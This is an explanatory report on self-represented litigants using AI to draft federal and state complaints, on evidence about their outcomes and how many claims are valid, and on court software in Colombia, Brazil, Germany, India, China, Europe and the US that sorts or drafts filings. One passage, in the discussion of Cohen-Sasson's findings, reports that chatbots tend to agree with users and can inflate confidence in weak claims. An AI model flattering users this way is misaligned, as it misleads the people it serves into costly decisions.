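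It also points to the federal government's retreat from enforcement in 2025, when the consumer protection bureau dropped or rolled back 42 actions and the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new lawsuits. This may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but it can't explain why the share rose by three percentage points in 2024.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines about 2.8 million federal filings and reports that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by 3 points a year afterwards. The number of filings had been recovering since 2021, but the share of people filing alone was nearly flat before the release. AI is the best available explanation for most, but not all, of the rise.

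The critique is stronger on detectors, although it wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from people without lawyers. According to the critique, detectors often mistake human writing for AI, particularly when the writer is not a native English speaker. But only one of 800 older complaints was flagged, which suggests that this mistake is rare with legal complaints. Detectors are more likely to miss AI text.

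Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from four state courts, in a study published in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers used filings in which judges had caught made-up citations as examples of documents AI had helped to write. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. The share of the Santa Clara complaints they examined that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The study left out debt collection suits.

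AI use rose far more steeply among people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of self-represented complaints showing AI use rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints. The method probably misses some AI use, since filings with made-up citations come from careless users and a careful user's complaint may look different. The researchers did not measure how the cases ended. A filter that treated AI-sounding prose as a sign of a weak claim would mark down about seven in ten people who sue without a lawyer in that county.

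### Do AI-drafted complaints do worse?

Shah and Levy found that outcomes barely changed. To compare old and new cases fairly, they looked only at those that ended within 180 days of filing, because a case filed last year has had no time to reach trial. These are the shares:

| How the case ended | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | about 23% |
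| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

A rough comparison of raw counts suggests that AI drafting has not brought in weaker cases from people without lawyers. Before AI, about 2,000 self-represented cases from each quarter ended within 180 days, and about 390 of them, or one in five, settled. By mid-2025, over 4,000 cases per quarter ended within 180 days, and over 900 settled. About 500 of the roughly 2,000 extra cases therefore settled, or one in four.

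The Georgetown critique goes further and takes the table as a sign that people without lawyers may be doing better, since they lose less and settle more. The rise in settlements may be a real improvement, but the fall in losses could reflect a change in who is in the data. Shah and Levy's cases include self-represented defendants, who can lose by a judgment against them. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19% of the total before AI to 9% in 2025. Fewer such defendants would mean fewer outright losses even if nobody's chances had improved.

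Cohen-Sasson reached a gloomier result by comparing complaints with each other. He collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory", where the rise was steepest. He scored each one on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged the high scorers, then subtracted the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that also scored highly. That left 13.9% of the recent complaints written without a court form.

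The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the 406 flagged ones and 53.6% of the 1,911 others. Flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered, 47.8% against 39%. More of the flagged complaints came from first-time filers, 79.4% against 70.2%, so habitual litigants taking up AI are not the main explanation. "First-time" here means only that the filer's name had not appeared earlier in the sample.

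He found no significant difference in win rates. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but only 47 flagged cases got that far. That makes three wins, and a fourth would have closed the gap. (These rates are higher than Shah and Levy's "under 1%" because Cohen-Sasson divides wins by judgments, while Shah and Levy divide them by all the cases that ended, including dismissals and settlements.)

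Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the extra dismissals. A chatbot can add citations and legal phrasing without adding the specific facts that federal courts look for. Easier drafting may also let people file cases that they would once have given up on. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak claim may become more confident in it, whereas a lawyer would have warned them. He could not tell from his data which of these explanations applied.

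#### How both studies can be right

Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, while Cohen-Sasson compares recent complaints that look AI-written with recent complaints that don't. If 14% of complaints look AI-written and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the dismissal rate for the whole group rises by only about one point. An effect that small can't be isolated within the three-point rise that Shah and Levy found.

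Timing may also explain part of the gap that Cohen-Sasson found. The share of flagged complaints rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, so flagged cases are newer on average. New cases that have already ended must have ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending, but he did not apply a fixed window like Shah and Levy's 180 days. Until someone repeats his comparison with a fixed window, the 7.5-point gap is better treated as an upper estimate of any harm from visible AI drafting.

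Errors in the flagging have the opposite effect, because they mix the two groups. Some flagged complaints were written without AI, since the score produces some false alarms. Many unflagged ones probably had help from AI that left no trace. If federal plaintiffs use AI at anything like the Santa Clara rate, the comparison group contains many AI-assisted complaints. Cohen-Sasson measured how complaints fare when the AI's style still shows, and those may be the ones nobody revised.

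Shah and Levy cite the 2013 eviction trial as evidence that legal help improves outcomes, while Cohen-Sasson cites it to support the view that surface-level help often doesn't. The trial supports both points because it compared having a lawyer for the whole case with having limited help. AI drafting resembles the limited help, or at least it did in the cases that had ended by 2025. Models have improved a good deal since, so the comparison may not hold for a complaint drafted in late 2026.

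### From "rarely wins" to "had no valid claim"

The argument for skimming these filings works only if low win rates mean that few of the claims were valid. But a valid claim can lose even in a perfect court, so the share of valid claims could be well above the win rate. The two also differ for other reasons. Shah and Levy's figures imply that, of every 100 self-represented cases that ended within 180 days in the AI period, 23 settled, a judge dismissed 63, and the self-represented side lost 13 and won at most one.

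#### Settlement

At least 23 of the 99 cases that were not wins should not be counted as losses, because they settled. Defendants seldom pay to settle a case they expect a judge to dismiss soon. Some do pay a small sum because answering the complaint would cost more, so a settlement is evidence of a valid claim but not proof.

Some plaintiffs get what they wanted without a settlement or a judgment. If the immigration agency decides an application after the applicant sues in Vermont, the lawsuit has worked. The court then closes the case because there is nothing left to order, so the records would not show a win.

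#### Procedural dismissal

Some of the 63 dismissals had nothing to do with whether the defendant did anything wrong. Cohen-Sasson counts three kinds of dismissal: the plaintiff stopped pursuing the case, the court had no power to hear it, or "other". The first two make up about a quarter of the dismissals in his sample, which would be about 16 of the 63 if the same share applied. A plaintiff who misses a deadline and drops out may have had a good claim. So may one who sued in the wrong court, like the Maine woman with the missing paycheck, although even a careful federal judge would have to dismiss her case.

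The remaining 47 or so are the hardest to interpret. "Other dismissal" includes complaints that fail to state a claim, either because the plaintiff has no case or because the plaintiff left out the facts that would show one. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has needed enough facts to make the claim plausible. The law professor Alexander Reinert studied older cases that had gone forward on thin complaints, which the newer standard would probably stop. A little over half of them ended well for the plaintiff, about the same share as cases with fuller complaints.

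Reinert's result is a strong reason not to treat a thin complaint as a weak claim, but it does not carry over directly to these 47 cases. Not all of his plaintiffs represented themselves, and courts had already allowed their cases to proceed. His result therefore does not imply that half of today's dismissed complaints would have succeeded.

It is also unclear how carefully judges read filings from people without lawyers. Richard Posner, a prominent federal appeals judge, resigned in 2017 partly because he thought his court wasn't treating these people fairly. That is one judge's opinion of one court, but he had seen the process from inside.

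#### Lack of counsel

A plaintiff can lose a valid claim through bad handling at any stage. James Tyminski, a lawyer who defends Ohio businesses, described such a case to Law360 Pulse. A self-represented woman suing his firm's client filed five or six very long new versions of her complaint, which he believes AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Although he was on the other side, Tyminski thinks that with a lawyer she "would have recovered something".

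This cause could explain some of the dismissals and some of the 13 losses. The eviction trial provides the only experimental measure of its size. There it accounted for roughly half of the losses among tenants whom lawyers expected to be able to help. The share must be lower among self-represented plaintiffs in general, because many have claims that a lawyer could not help. Levy found that court reforms did not raise win rates, but those reforms did not give anyone a lawyer, so the finding leaves open whether lawyers would raise them.

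Some of the 13 also had valid claims in the sense used here, because a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss and then loses on the evidence had a claim that deserved to go forward. Others were defendants.

#### Selection

The sceptic's best argument is selection. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings turn down cases they expect to lose, so people without lawyers should have weaker claims on average. This must be true to some extent, and it could explain a good part of the 47 unexplained dismissals.

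But lawyers also turn cases down for other reasons. Charles Ray Johnson's wage claim in South Dakota was well documented but worth only a few hundred dollars, less than a lawyer would charge for an afternoon's work. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities over their admissions decisions. According to Law360 Pulse, some didn't want to fight institutions with far more money, and others feared threats. Zhong has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss in one of the suits.

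Racial disparities in representation are another reason to doubt that lawyers select cases on merit alone. Myrick and colleagues found that Black plaintiffs in employment discrimination cases were 2.5 times as likely as white plaintiffs to file without a lawyer, a larger gap than for sex, occupation or any other trait they tested. Merit could explain this gap only if Black workers' claims were much weaker on average. Michalski (2022) found that self-represented federal litigants disproportionately live in communities that are not homogeneously white, even after accounting for income and population. A program trained to treat the lack of a lawyer as a sign of a weak claim will also reproduce these patterns.

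Workers with a discrimination claim and no lawyer typically abandon it before filing, according to Kaiser and Quintanilla. Those who sue alone are the persistent ones, who may have strong claims or may just feel deeply wronged. AI makes it easier to persist, so it could be leading more people of both kinds to sue.

#### What range does this allow?

No study has observed merit directly, so the evidence gives a range rather than a single estimate. The low end is about 12 valid cases out of 100, assuming that half of the 23 settlements were small payments to end bad cases and that every dismissal and loss was deserved. Counting all the settlements as valid cases raises the figure to about 24.

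The high estimate adds the 16 dismissals on procedural grounds and the 13 losses, which brings the total to about 53 without counting any of the other 47 dismissals. If one in ten of those 47 was a valid claim, badly pleaded, the total rises to about 58. The high estimate is certainly too high, because courts were right to dismiss some of the 16 and some of the 13 losing parties were defendants. The low estimate is more secure because it assumes only that some defendants paid because the claims had merit.

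Between an eighth and a little over half of these cases may therefore have been valid, while the win rate is under 1%. These 100 cases all ended within 180 days, as only about a third of self-represented cases do. The slower cases should contain more valid claims, since they include most of those that survive a motion to dismiss.

To narrow the range, someone would have to reread the files of people who lost. A Stanford team has done this for defendants. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt collection cases that the Los Angeles court had decided for the collector by default, because the person sued did not respond. In 4% of them, seven or eight cases, the collector's papers had defects so serious that the court should not have given judgment. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and in 32% the papers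 contained errors that the collector should have had to fix before judgment. The auditors checked only the paperwork, so they would not have caught a debt that the person had already paid.

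## Where is AI already sorting court filings, and what did the trials measure?

Courts in Latin America, the United States, Europe and Asia already run software on incoming filings, and nearly all of them call it an assistant that leaves the decision to a person. That description covers two kinds of software. One summarises cases or drafts rulings from files somebody has already opened, so a judge who doubts a draft can check it against the papers. The other labels or ranks files, which affects which ones get opened at all, and judges have no occasion to check files that never reach them.

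The best-documented tool of the second kind belongs to Colombia's Constitutional Court, because outside researchers followed it while the Court was still building it.

### Every rights case in Colombia goes to one court

Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge for urgent protection of a fundamental right through a procedure called the tutela. The judge has ten days to rule, and every ruling then goes to the Constitutional Court, which may review it. The Court received 620,242 cases in 2019, about 12,000 a week, according to Saavedra and Upegui's *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (2021), a study for the Colombian legal research centre Dejusticia. The Court issued 404 rulings on such cases that year, roughly one for every 1,500 it received. By 2026 it was receiving about 5,000 cases a day, double the 2019 rate, according to *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales,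 no sustituirlas* (2026), from Universidad del Rosario, the Bogotá university that helped build the PretorIA software.

Law student interns in the justices' offices write summary sheets on the cases. A unit with one member from each of the nine offices supervises the interns and preselects cases. Two justices, chosen by lot each month, then pick from these and from any cases that citizens have asked them to consider. They don't have to explain why they passed over a case, and nobody can appeal. For the next 15 days, another justice, the attorney general, the ombudsman or the state's legal defence agency can insist that they look again. After that, the file goes back to the court it came from and is archived.

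Sierra Cadena (2024), a law professor who led the Colombian side of the software project, cites the developer's figure of 16 minutes for a lawyer's first reading of one ruling. At that pace, 12,000 rulings take 3,200 hours, a full week's work for 80 people. The lawyers were marking each ruling against a long list of criteria, so an intern deciding only whether a case looks interesting would be faster, but probably not fast enough to read every file carefully.

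Claimants whose cases the Court does not select have already had a ruling from a judge, and often a second one on appeal. Colombian law gives nobody a right to be selected. Wrongly passing over a case therefore does less harm here than in a system that decides whether a claimant reaches a judge at all. It can still do harm, because the Court can reverse the lower ruling and extend its decision to other people in the same situation.

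### From Prometea to PretorIA

Since 2017, the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires, Argentina, which gives a legal opinion on certain cases before the city's highest court, has used a system called Prometea. It compares a new case with earlier ones, finds how the office resolved those, and drafts the same opinion for the prosecutor to sign. Prometea's published results are about speed. A 2020 Inter-American Development Bank study, cited by Universidad del Rosario, found that it cut the time to prepare a tender document from 90 minutes to one, and the time to process a request to send a case to trial from 167 days to 38.

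Prometea's lead developer, Juan Corvalán, visited Bogotá in 2018 after hearing about the piles of tutela files in the Court's hallways. His laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, IALAB, tried Prometea on Colombian rulings between November 2018 and January 2019. IALAB announced that the system had processed 2,016 rulings and flagged 32 as the most urgent in under two minutes, and said the same work would take a person 96 working days.

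This is the most quoted result in the field, and it measures only speed. It implies that a person reads 21 rulings a day, which is plausible. Judging whether the system picked the right 32 requires knowing how many of the other 1,984 were urgent, and the announcement didn't give that count. In its own list of lessons from the trial, the Constitutional Court was much more cautious, citing poor data quality, the difficulty of processing natural language, and variables that could introduce bias.

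The Court then spent several months looking at alternatives before it chose IALAB again. The second round produced a system in July 2020, which the Court named PretorIA. According to Saavedra and Upegui, who interviewed the Court's technical team, PretorIA does not use prediction, unlike the earlier system. Staff from the justices' offices chose categories that matter for selection, such as whether the claimant is a child. Programmers then wrote explicit rules for detecting each one, using keywords, sentence patterns and the relations between them. A rule for "child" might look for an age under 18 and exclude passages about somebody else's child. PretorIA applies the rules to a ruling and lists the categories it finds on a summary sheet. Staff can also search all rulings by category and see statistics. PretorIA does not suggest cases, although IALAB's website continued to attribute the two-minute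 result to it.

Sierra Cadena instead describes PretorIA as supervised machine learning, meaning that the software infers rules from examples that people have labelled. The record of the handover supports Saavedra and Upegui's description. In September 2020 IALAB ran sessions for the Court's engineers on "regular expressions", which are text patterns that a programmer writes by hand, and on writing classification rules. The Court may have changed the method since.

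When a handwritten rule fails to detect that a case involves a child, an engineer can find the rule and fix it, whereas a system that learned from examples can make the same mistake without anyone being able to say why. PretorIA's new rule-based design can still miss facts, because it works mainly from the lower judge's ruling, not from what the claimant wrote. If the judge never mentioned that the claimant was homeless, the rules have nothing to match, so the claimants whom a judge listened to least may get the fewest labels.

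The Court paid nothing for the software. Colombian companies and other organizations funded it through the university and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce. Two of the funders, Cafam and Colsubsidio, are welfare funds that also provide health care, and the first PretorIA pilot concerned health claims. Saavedra and Upegui found that the arrangement kept donors out of the design, and they report no sign of influence.

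### What "92% reliable" means

The only accuracy figures come from Sierra Cadena, one of the system's builders. The team needed at least 2,500 rulings to develop the system, which was 92% reliable in the pilot. Reliability fell to 80% in the implementation phase, when the criteria were harder both legally and procedurally. By then there were 33 criteria, including the claimant's health, the judge's decision and whether the claimant belonged to a specially protected group. The team had added signs of vulnerability such as extreme poverty because it feared that a simpler system would overlook complicated human situations.

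He does not explain what the 80% is a percentage of. If it refers to rulings, one in five has at least one mistake on its sheet, which at the 2019 rate would be about 2,400 rulings a week. If it refers to individual labels, a sheet with 33 of them would contain six or seven mistakes on average. Either way, the figure does not separate labels the software wrongly added from labels it wrongly left out. An intern who opens the ruling will notice a label that doesn't belong. A missing label is worse, because somebody searching for cases about homeless claimants will not see a ruling that lacks the label for homelessness.

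The size of the test also limits what it could show. It used 2,500 rulings, about as many as arrived in one day in 2019. If one ruling in a hundred involved a rare and urgent situation, the test set would contain 25 of them. A rule that missed five of those and made no other errors would classify 99.8% of the rulings correctly while missing a fifth of the cases it was written to find.

When the Court checked the first batches of labels, it found that its staff and the labelling team understood some criteria differently, and they took more than 40 days to agree on definitions. A later agreement rate therefore partly measures how well the team wrote down the Court's view. That is useful, but a case that is important for a reason the Court had not yet thought of would fit none of the 33 criteria.

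Saavedra and Upegui concluded that PretorIA had no direct effect on anyone's rights, since nobody has a right to have their case selected and people still choose the cases. This is legally sound. They also recommended watching how staff used the system in practice, and the Court's team told them it would have to keep labeling new batches by hand for as long as it used this technique. They proposed measuring the system's benefits by the time an intern needs per summary and the number of cases the justices get through in a month, neither of which would show whether staff had stopped finding important cases.

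The Colombian procedure already allows a test for missed cases, because officials can insist that the Court reconsider a case the justices passed over. If the Court then selects the case, it has acknowledged a miss, and it could check which labels PretorIA had given that ruling. Neither Saavedra and Upegui nor Sierra Cadena reports anyone doing this.

In December 2020 the Court planned to start using the system the following year and had no plans to reduce the number of interns. In July 2026 Erick Rincón, dean of law at Universidad del Rosario, described it as selecting cases according to the judge's criteria while supporting only an administrative step. Selecting goes further than labelling, so either the system now does more than it did in 2020 or Rincón was speaking loosely. The difference matters because software that selects rulings decides which ones an intern gets, while an intern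 may still read a ruling that has only been labelled.

IALAB and the university also built two prototypes of the other kind of tool for Colombia's highest administrative court, the Council of State. One detects a conflict between two brand names in a trademark dispute and fills in a model judgment in about seven minutes. The other asks the user questions and assembles a draft ruling on whether a member of congress was eligible for election. A person with no experience produced a draft with it in eight and a half minutes. Sierra Cadena says the project ended for lack of money and because other judges on the Council did not want it. These tools would not have caused any case to go unread, though a hurried judge might have signed a bad draft.

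### Brazil sorts appeals by the question they raise

Brazil's Supreme Court, the STF, also receives far more cases than it can read, but it uses software at a different point. An extraordinary appeal, which raises a constitutional question, must have "general repercussion", meaning that the question matters beyond the two parties. The Court decides each such question once, as a numbered theme, and lower courts apply the answer to every other case that raises it. Someone therefore has to match each incoming appeal with the right theme.

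VICTOR, which the Court developed with the University of Brasília, does this matching. Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas, in *Uma análise da adequação normativa e constitucional do Projeto Victor*, say it supports the triage and categorisation of extraordinary appeals. It turns scanned papers into text, picks out the relevant documents, and proposes a theme. At first it covered only the 27 most common themes. The result that the Court's leadership publicised was again the time saved, with VICTOR taking five seconds to do work that took an employee between 40 minutes and an hour.

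Once the Court has decided a theme, an appeal assigned to it normally goes back to the lower court, which applies the existing answer. If VICTOR files an appeal with an unusual point under a common theme, the appeal could go back with the rest, and the appellant would get the answer to a different question. Staff are supposed to confirm VICTOR's proposal. How often they correct it would be the most informative figure about the system, and the five-second time doesn't measure that. If an employee really spent 40 minutes finding the theme before and now glances at a suggestion, most of the time saved is time that somebody used to spend on the appeal.

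The STF's later tools move towards drafting. In a dissertation at the University of Brasília, Macedo traces their development from VICTOR through VitórIA, which groups similar cases, and RAFA 2030, which classifies cases by the United Nations' development goals, to MARIA, a generative tool that drafts judicial texts. Macedo also found that tools for classifying, summarising and sorting were still the most common in Brazilian courts, and that the courts relied heavily on private products such as GPT-4 and Copilot.

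In 2025 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's top court for federal law outside the constitution, introduced STJ Logos, a generative tool that both drafts the report on a case and analyses whether an appeal is admissible. A judge could use that analysis to check a conclusion reached independently or could simply adopt it, and the written record would look the same either way.

FGV's *Tecnologias Aplicadas à Gestão de Conflitos no Poder Judiciário* (2025), a survey by a Brazilian university, covers the AI tools of these two courts, the top labour court and two others. It relied on information from the courts, so it is useful for learning each tool's purpose but is weak evidence of error rates, since a court that has never checked for missed appeals has no figure to report.

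### Two German tools for thousands of similar claims

Mass claims seem the easiest to handle with software because the cases differ in only a few details. Two German courts worked with IBM on tools for them. OLGA serves the higher regional court in Stuttgart, which received thousands of appeals from car owners over manipulated diesel engines. It extracts facts from the papers and groups appeals that raise the same issues, so that judges can deal with them together. Frauke, a prototype for the local court in Frankfurt, handles passengers' claims against airlines over delayed and cancelled flights. It extracts details such as the flight and the reason for the delay, and once the judge has decided, it proposes standard paragraphs for the judgment.

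IBM, an AI vendor, reports that AI assistance relieves judges of repetitive tasks and that some court systems can cut processing time by more than half, a figure Ferrari and colleagues repeat. The figure may well be right, since copying flight data into nearly identical judgments is slow work that needs little thought.

Frauke is a drafting tool, because a judge decides each claim before the standard text is added. OLGA is a sorting tool, but a fairly safe one, because it does not put any appeal at the back of a queue and car owners at this level must have a lawyer, who can object if a ruling ignores the client's unusual facts. The error to count would be an appeal that was put in the wrong group and received that group's standard answer. The halved processing time does not show how often this happens.

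The same software would be riskier in a court where most claimants have no lawyer, because few of them could tell that they had been put in the wrong group.

### Software at the filing counter

In India, the Supreme Court's registry checks each new filing for defects, such as missing documents or the wrong format, and the case normally does not reach a judge until the party has fixed them. The Court and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras have developed software that finds such defects automatically and works inside the electronic filing system. By 2025 they had given a prototype to about 200 of the lawyers entitled to file at the Court.

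Giving the tool to lawyers first was sensible, because a lawyer who learns of a defect before filing can fix it and lose nothing. If the registry runs the same check after filing, a false alarm sends a good case back, and a litigant without a lawyer may not know how to respond. The natural measure is how many filings never return after the registry objects to them, compared with the number before the software was introduced. Such tools are usually measured by how often they find the same defects as registry staff, which doesn't count the people who never refile.

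China has gone furthest in building AI into routine court work. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to the country's ambition to lead in AI, its wish to strengthen the judiciary's legitimacy, and its need to standardise a very large system. National software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and some regions offer "robojudges" and self-service mediation. Courts also use AI to review filings. Since 2015 they have had to register a complaint that meets the formal conditions, which software can check. Before that, they could examine a complaint at length before accepting it. In 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen introduced a system, built on a language model, that covers a civil case from filing to the draft judgment.

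If one system covers every stage and misunderstands a claim at filing, the same misunderstanding may turn up in the summary the judge reads and in the draft that follows. The judge would see three documents that agree and could take that as confirmation.

American clerks' offices use software for docketing, entering each new document in the court's log under the right type. The clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, has done so since 2018. Typically the software files a document itself when its confidence is high and passes the rest to a clerk. Offices judge it by how often its entries match a clerk's, as with the 95% figure from Texas. A wrong entry can matter because a judge's list of things to decide comes from the log. If the software enters a tenant's request to stop an eviction as ordinary correspondence, the request doesn't appear on the list, and the eviction may go ahead before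 anybody notices.

### Strasbourg has data that outsiders lack

At the European Court of Human Rights, single judges already reject most applications, but automated sorting is still only planned. In the best-known experiment, run outside the Court in 2016, the computer scientist Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a program on 584 of the Court's cases to predict whether the Court had found a violation. The program was right 79% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the cases were violations.

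This is poor evidence that software could filter applications, though people sometimes cite it for that. The program worked from the Court's published judgments, not from what applicants wrote. In those judgments, lawyers had already set out the facts in an orderly way, knowing how the case had ended. All 584 cases had also got past the single judge. A filter would have to tell such cases from the tens of thousands a year that do not, and the Court does not publish the rejections. Only the Court has the files needed to build or test such a filter.

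If the Court trained a filter on its own past rejections, the filter would learn to reproduce them. An application like Pia Deleuran's, in which the judge appears to have ruled on the wrong article of the Convention, would enter the training data as a correct rejection.

### American pilots that summarise and draft

US courts have been more cautious. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to bad early experiences with software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, concern for due process and judges' independence, and the lack of a central body that could impose a system. As a result, the pilots are local and scattered.

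The most prominent trials involve Learned Hand, a company that makes AI tools for courts. In Los Angeles, about six civil judges began trying its software in 2026. It summarises the parties' papers and helps with research and drafting. The judges already have these cases, so the software cannot stop a case from reaching a judge, but its summary could leave something out. A pilot this small can show whether the judges like the tool and how much time they think it saves. It is too small to catch an omission that happens in one case out of several hundred, unless somebody rereads the full papers each time.

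The Michigan Supreme Court has also turned to Learned Hand, after benchmarking the software on past cases. Like the US Supreme Court, it chooses most of its cases, and its staff lawyers report to the justices on the applications. The justices' main decision at this stage is whether to look further, so a summary that makes an application sound routine can lead them to reject it. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the judge has to rule on the motion however it is summarized.

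Testing software on past cases is inexpensive, harmless to the people involved, and better than no test. But these tests measure how well the software matches the court's past decisions, including its mistakes. For example, every petition that made the same argument as Clarence Gideon's handwritten one, against the same precedent, had presumably failed before his, so software tuned to agree with those outcomes would have recommended denying it.

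Companies also sell software that screens petitions by listing the claims in each document and checking whether it contains what the law requires for each claim. This comes closest to recommending rejection. Because most petitions fail, a vendor's overall accuracy figure can be high even if the software marks many valid petitions as weak. Before signing a contract, any court with a few hundred granted petitions on file can find out in an afternoon how many of them the software marks as weak.

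### What the trials counted

The table sets out each system by what becomes of a filing that the software passes over.

| System | What the software does | Who sees a filing it passes over or gets wrong | What its makers or users measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometea (trial in Colombia) | Suggested urgent cases | Nobody, if staff relied on the list | 32 of 2,016 rulings picked in two minutes | Ended January 2019 |
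| PretorIA (Colombia) | Labels rulings, supports search | Interns, if they read beyond the search results | 92% reliability in the pilot, 80% later | Supporting selection in 2026 |
| VICTOR (Brazil) | Matches appeals with themes | Staff who confirm the theme | Five seconds instead of 40 minutes or more | Newer tools have joined it |
| MARIA and STJ Logos (Brazil) | Draft texts; STJ Logos also analyses admissibility | The judge, who has the file | No error figure in the accounts above | In use since 2024 and 2025 |
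| OLGA (Germany) | Groups similar appeals | The judge and the parties' lawyers | IBM's figure of time cut by over half | Built for the diesel appeals |
| Frauke (Germany) | Extracts data, proposes standard text | The judge, who decides first | Time saved | Prototype |
| Defect checker (India) | Finds formal defects | Registry staff | Agreement on defects is the natural test | Prototype with lawyers in 2025 |
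| Filing review (China) | Checks formal conditions | Filing staff | Speed and coverage of tasks | In use |
| Automated docketing (US) | Enters documents in the log | A clerk, if the software is unsure | Match with clerks' entries | In use in several counties |
| Learned Hand (Los Angeles) | Summarises, helps to draft | The judge, who has the file | Experience of about six judges | Pilot, 2026 |
| Learned Hand (Michigan) | Helps with review of applications | Staff lawyers and justices, if they read past the summary | Performance on past cases | Adopted after the benchmark |

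The measurements in the fourth column are of time saved or agreement with what staff did or would have done, and none is a miss rate. Both are reasonable for a court to measure, since a tool that saves no time is not worth having, and one that constantly disagrees with experienced clerks probably has something wrong with it.

Time saved is an ambiguous measure because its value depends on what the staff stop doing. Staff in Frankfurt stop copying flight numbers, while staff in Brasília may stop reading appeals closely enough to notice unusual points, yet both count as time saved. Accounts of these systems also seldom cover how staff use the saved hours. In Colombia, the Court will miss fewer cases if its interns spend those hours on rulings that nobody would otherwise have opened, but it will miss more if a future budget removes the interns, even with the same software and the same 80% figure.

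Agreement has a different limit, because it can show that a machine is about as good as the existing process, but that process may be as poor as the one in Louisiana's Fifth Circuit. Courts can tolerate not knowing the miss rate of tools that draft or summarise, since a judge still has the file and the parties can read the ruling. They do need to know it for PretorIA, VICTOR, automated docketing and petition screening, but a court cannot tell from the published evidence on those four whether the software loses one valid filing in a thousand or one in five.

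## How can an AI system miss a valid claim?

A court can miss a valid claim because of a problem at any stage from the software's training to the judge's signature, even if every program works as its makers intended. Some problems start with the examples the software learned from, and others with how a court uses a score or summary. Several can affect the same filing in turn, as the following invented case shows.

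Teresa Boyle, a warehouse packer, sues her former employer without a lawyer. She types three pages under the heading "DISCRIMINATION". The first two describe a supervisor who shouted at her and gave a friend the better shifts, a broken locker, bus fares and her blood pressure. Halfway down page three, she writes that she complained to the Labor Department about unpaid overtime, and that nine days later the supervisor told her "you went to the goverment so your done" and fired her. Federal wage law forbids employers to fire workers for such complaints. A careful reader would let this retaliation claim go forward and set the rest aside.

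### Learning from old dismissals

According to Ferrari and colleagues, court software that predicts outcomes looks for patterns in past data, including admissibility rulings and how cases ended, and bases its recommendations on those patterns. To build a filter this way, programmers collect thousands of old complaints, label each one "dismissed" or "went forward", and let the software find the features that separate the two groups. A new complaint that resembles the dismissed ones gets a low score.

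The label omits the reason for the dismissal. About a quarter of the dismissals in Cohen-Sasson's sample were procedural, for example because the plaintiff dropped out, so about 250 of every 1,000 dismissals would not be evidence about merit. Plaintiffs who drop out may have moved house or fallen ill. Any detail in a filing that tends to accompany such trouble, such as a shelter's address, then counts against later claimants who share it. Fikfak and Helfer (2026), in *AI and Courts*, weigh bias of this kind against the speed that automation offers international human rights courts.

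A program that copies judges can sometimes make better decisions than they do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study of bail decisions in which a program learned to predict what judges would do. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did, probably because each judge is sometimes swayed by things that don't matter, and learning from many judges averages out those lapses. But the program can't average out a mistake that all the judges make. If every judge in a court dismisses complaints that lack the usual legal phrases, the program will do the same, and more consistently.

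A court can limit the damage by having staff record the reason for each old dismissal before anyone trains software on these cases.

### The same facts in different words

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give different answers when the same facts are written differently. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' questions in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged, such as adding typos, extra spaces, anxious phrasing or colourful language. They asked four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test.

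All nine changes made the models more likely to revise their advice about managing at home, typically by 7 to 9 percentage points and by about 13 for colourful language. Most of the changes also made the models wrongly recommend less care more often, as judged by Gourabathina and colleagues. Colourful language raised that error rate by about 6 points on the home-care question.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared five models with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the cases were reworded in more emotional or colloquial language, accuracy fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o and about 16 for Qwen2.5. Some rewrites might have changed the medical content, so the team also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer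 stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and that of two other models fell by 13 or more.

The models in this second study mostly erred towards unnecessary care, the opposite of the earlier result. In a court, the same tendency would produce needless referrals instead of missed claims. The direction of error seems to depend on the model and the task, so a court has to test the model it plans to use.

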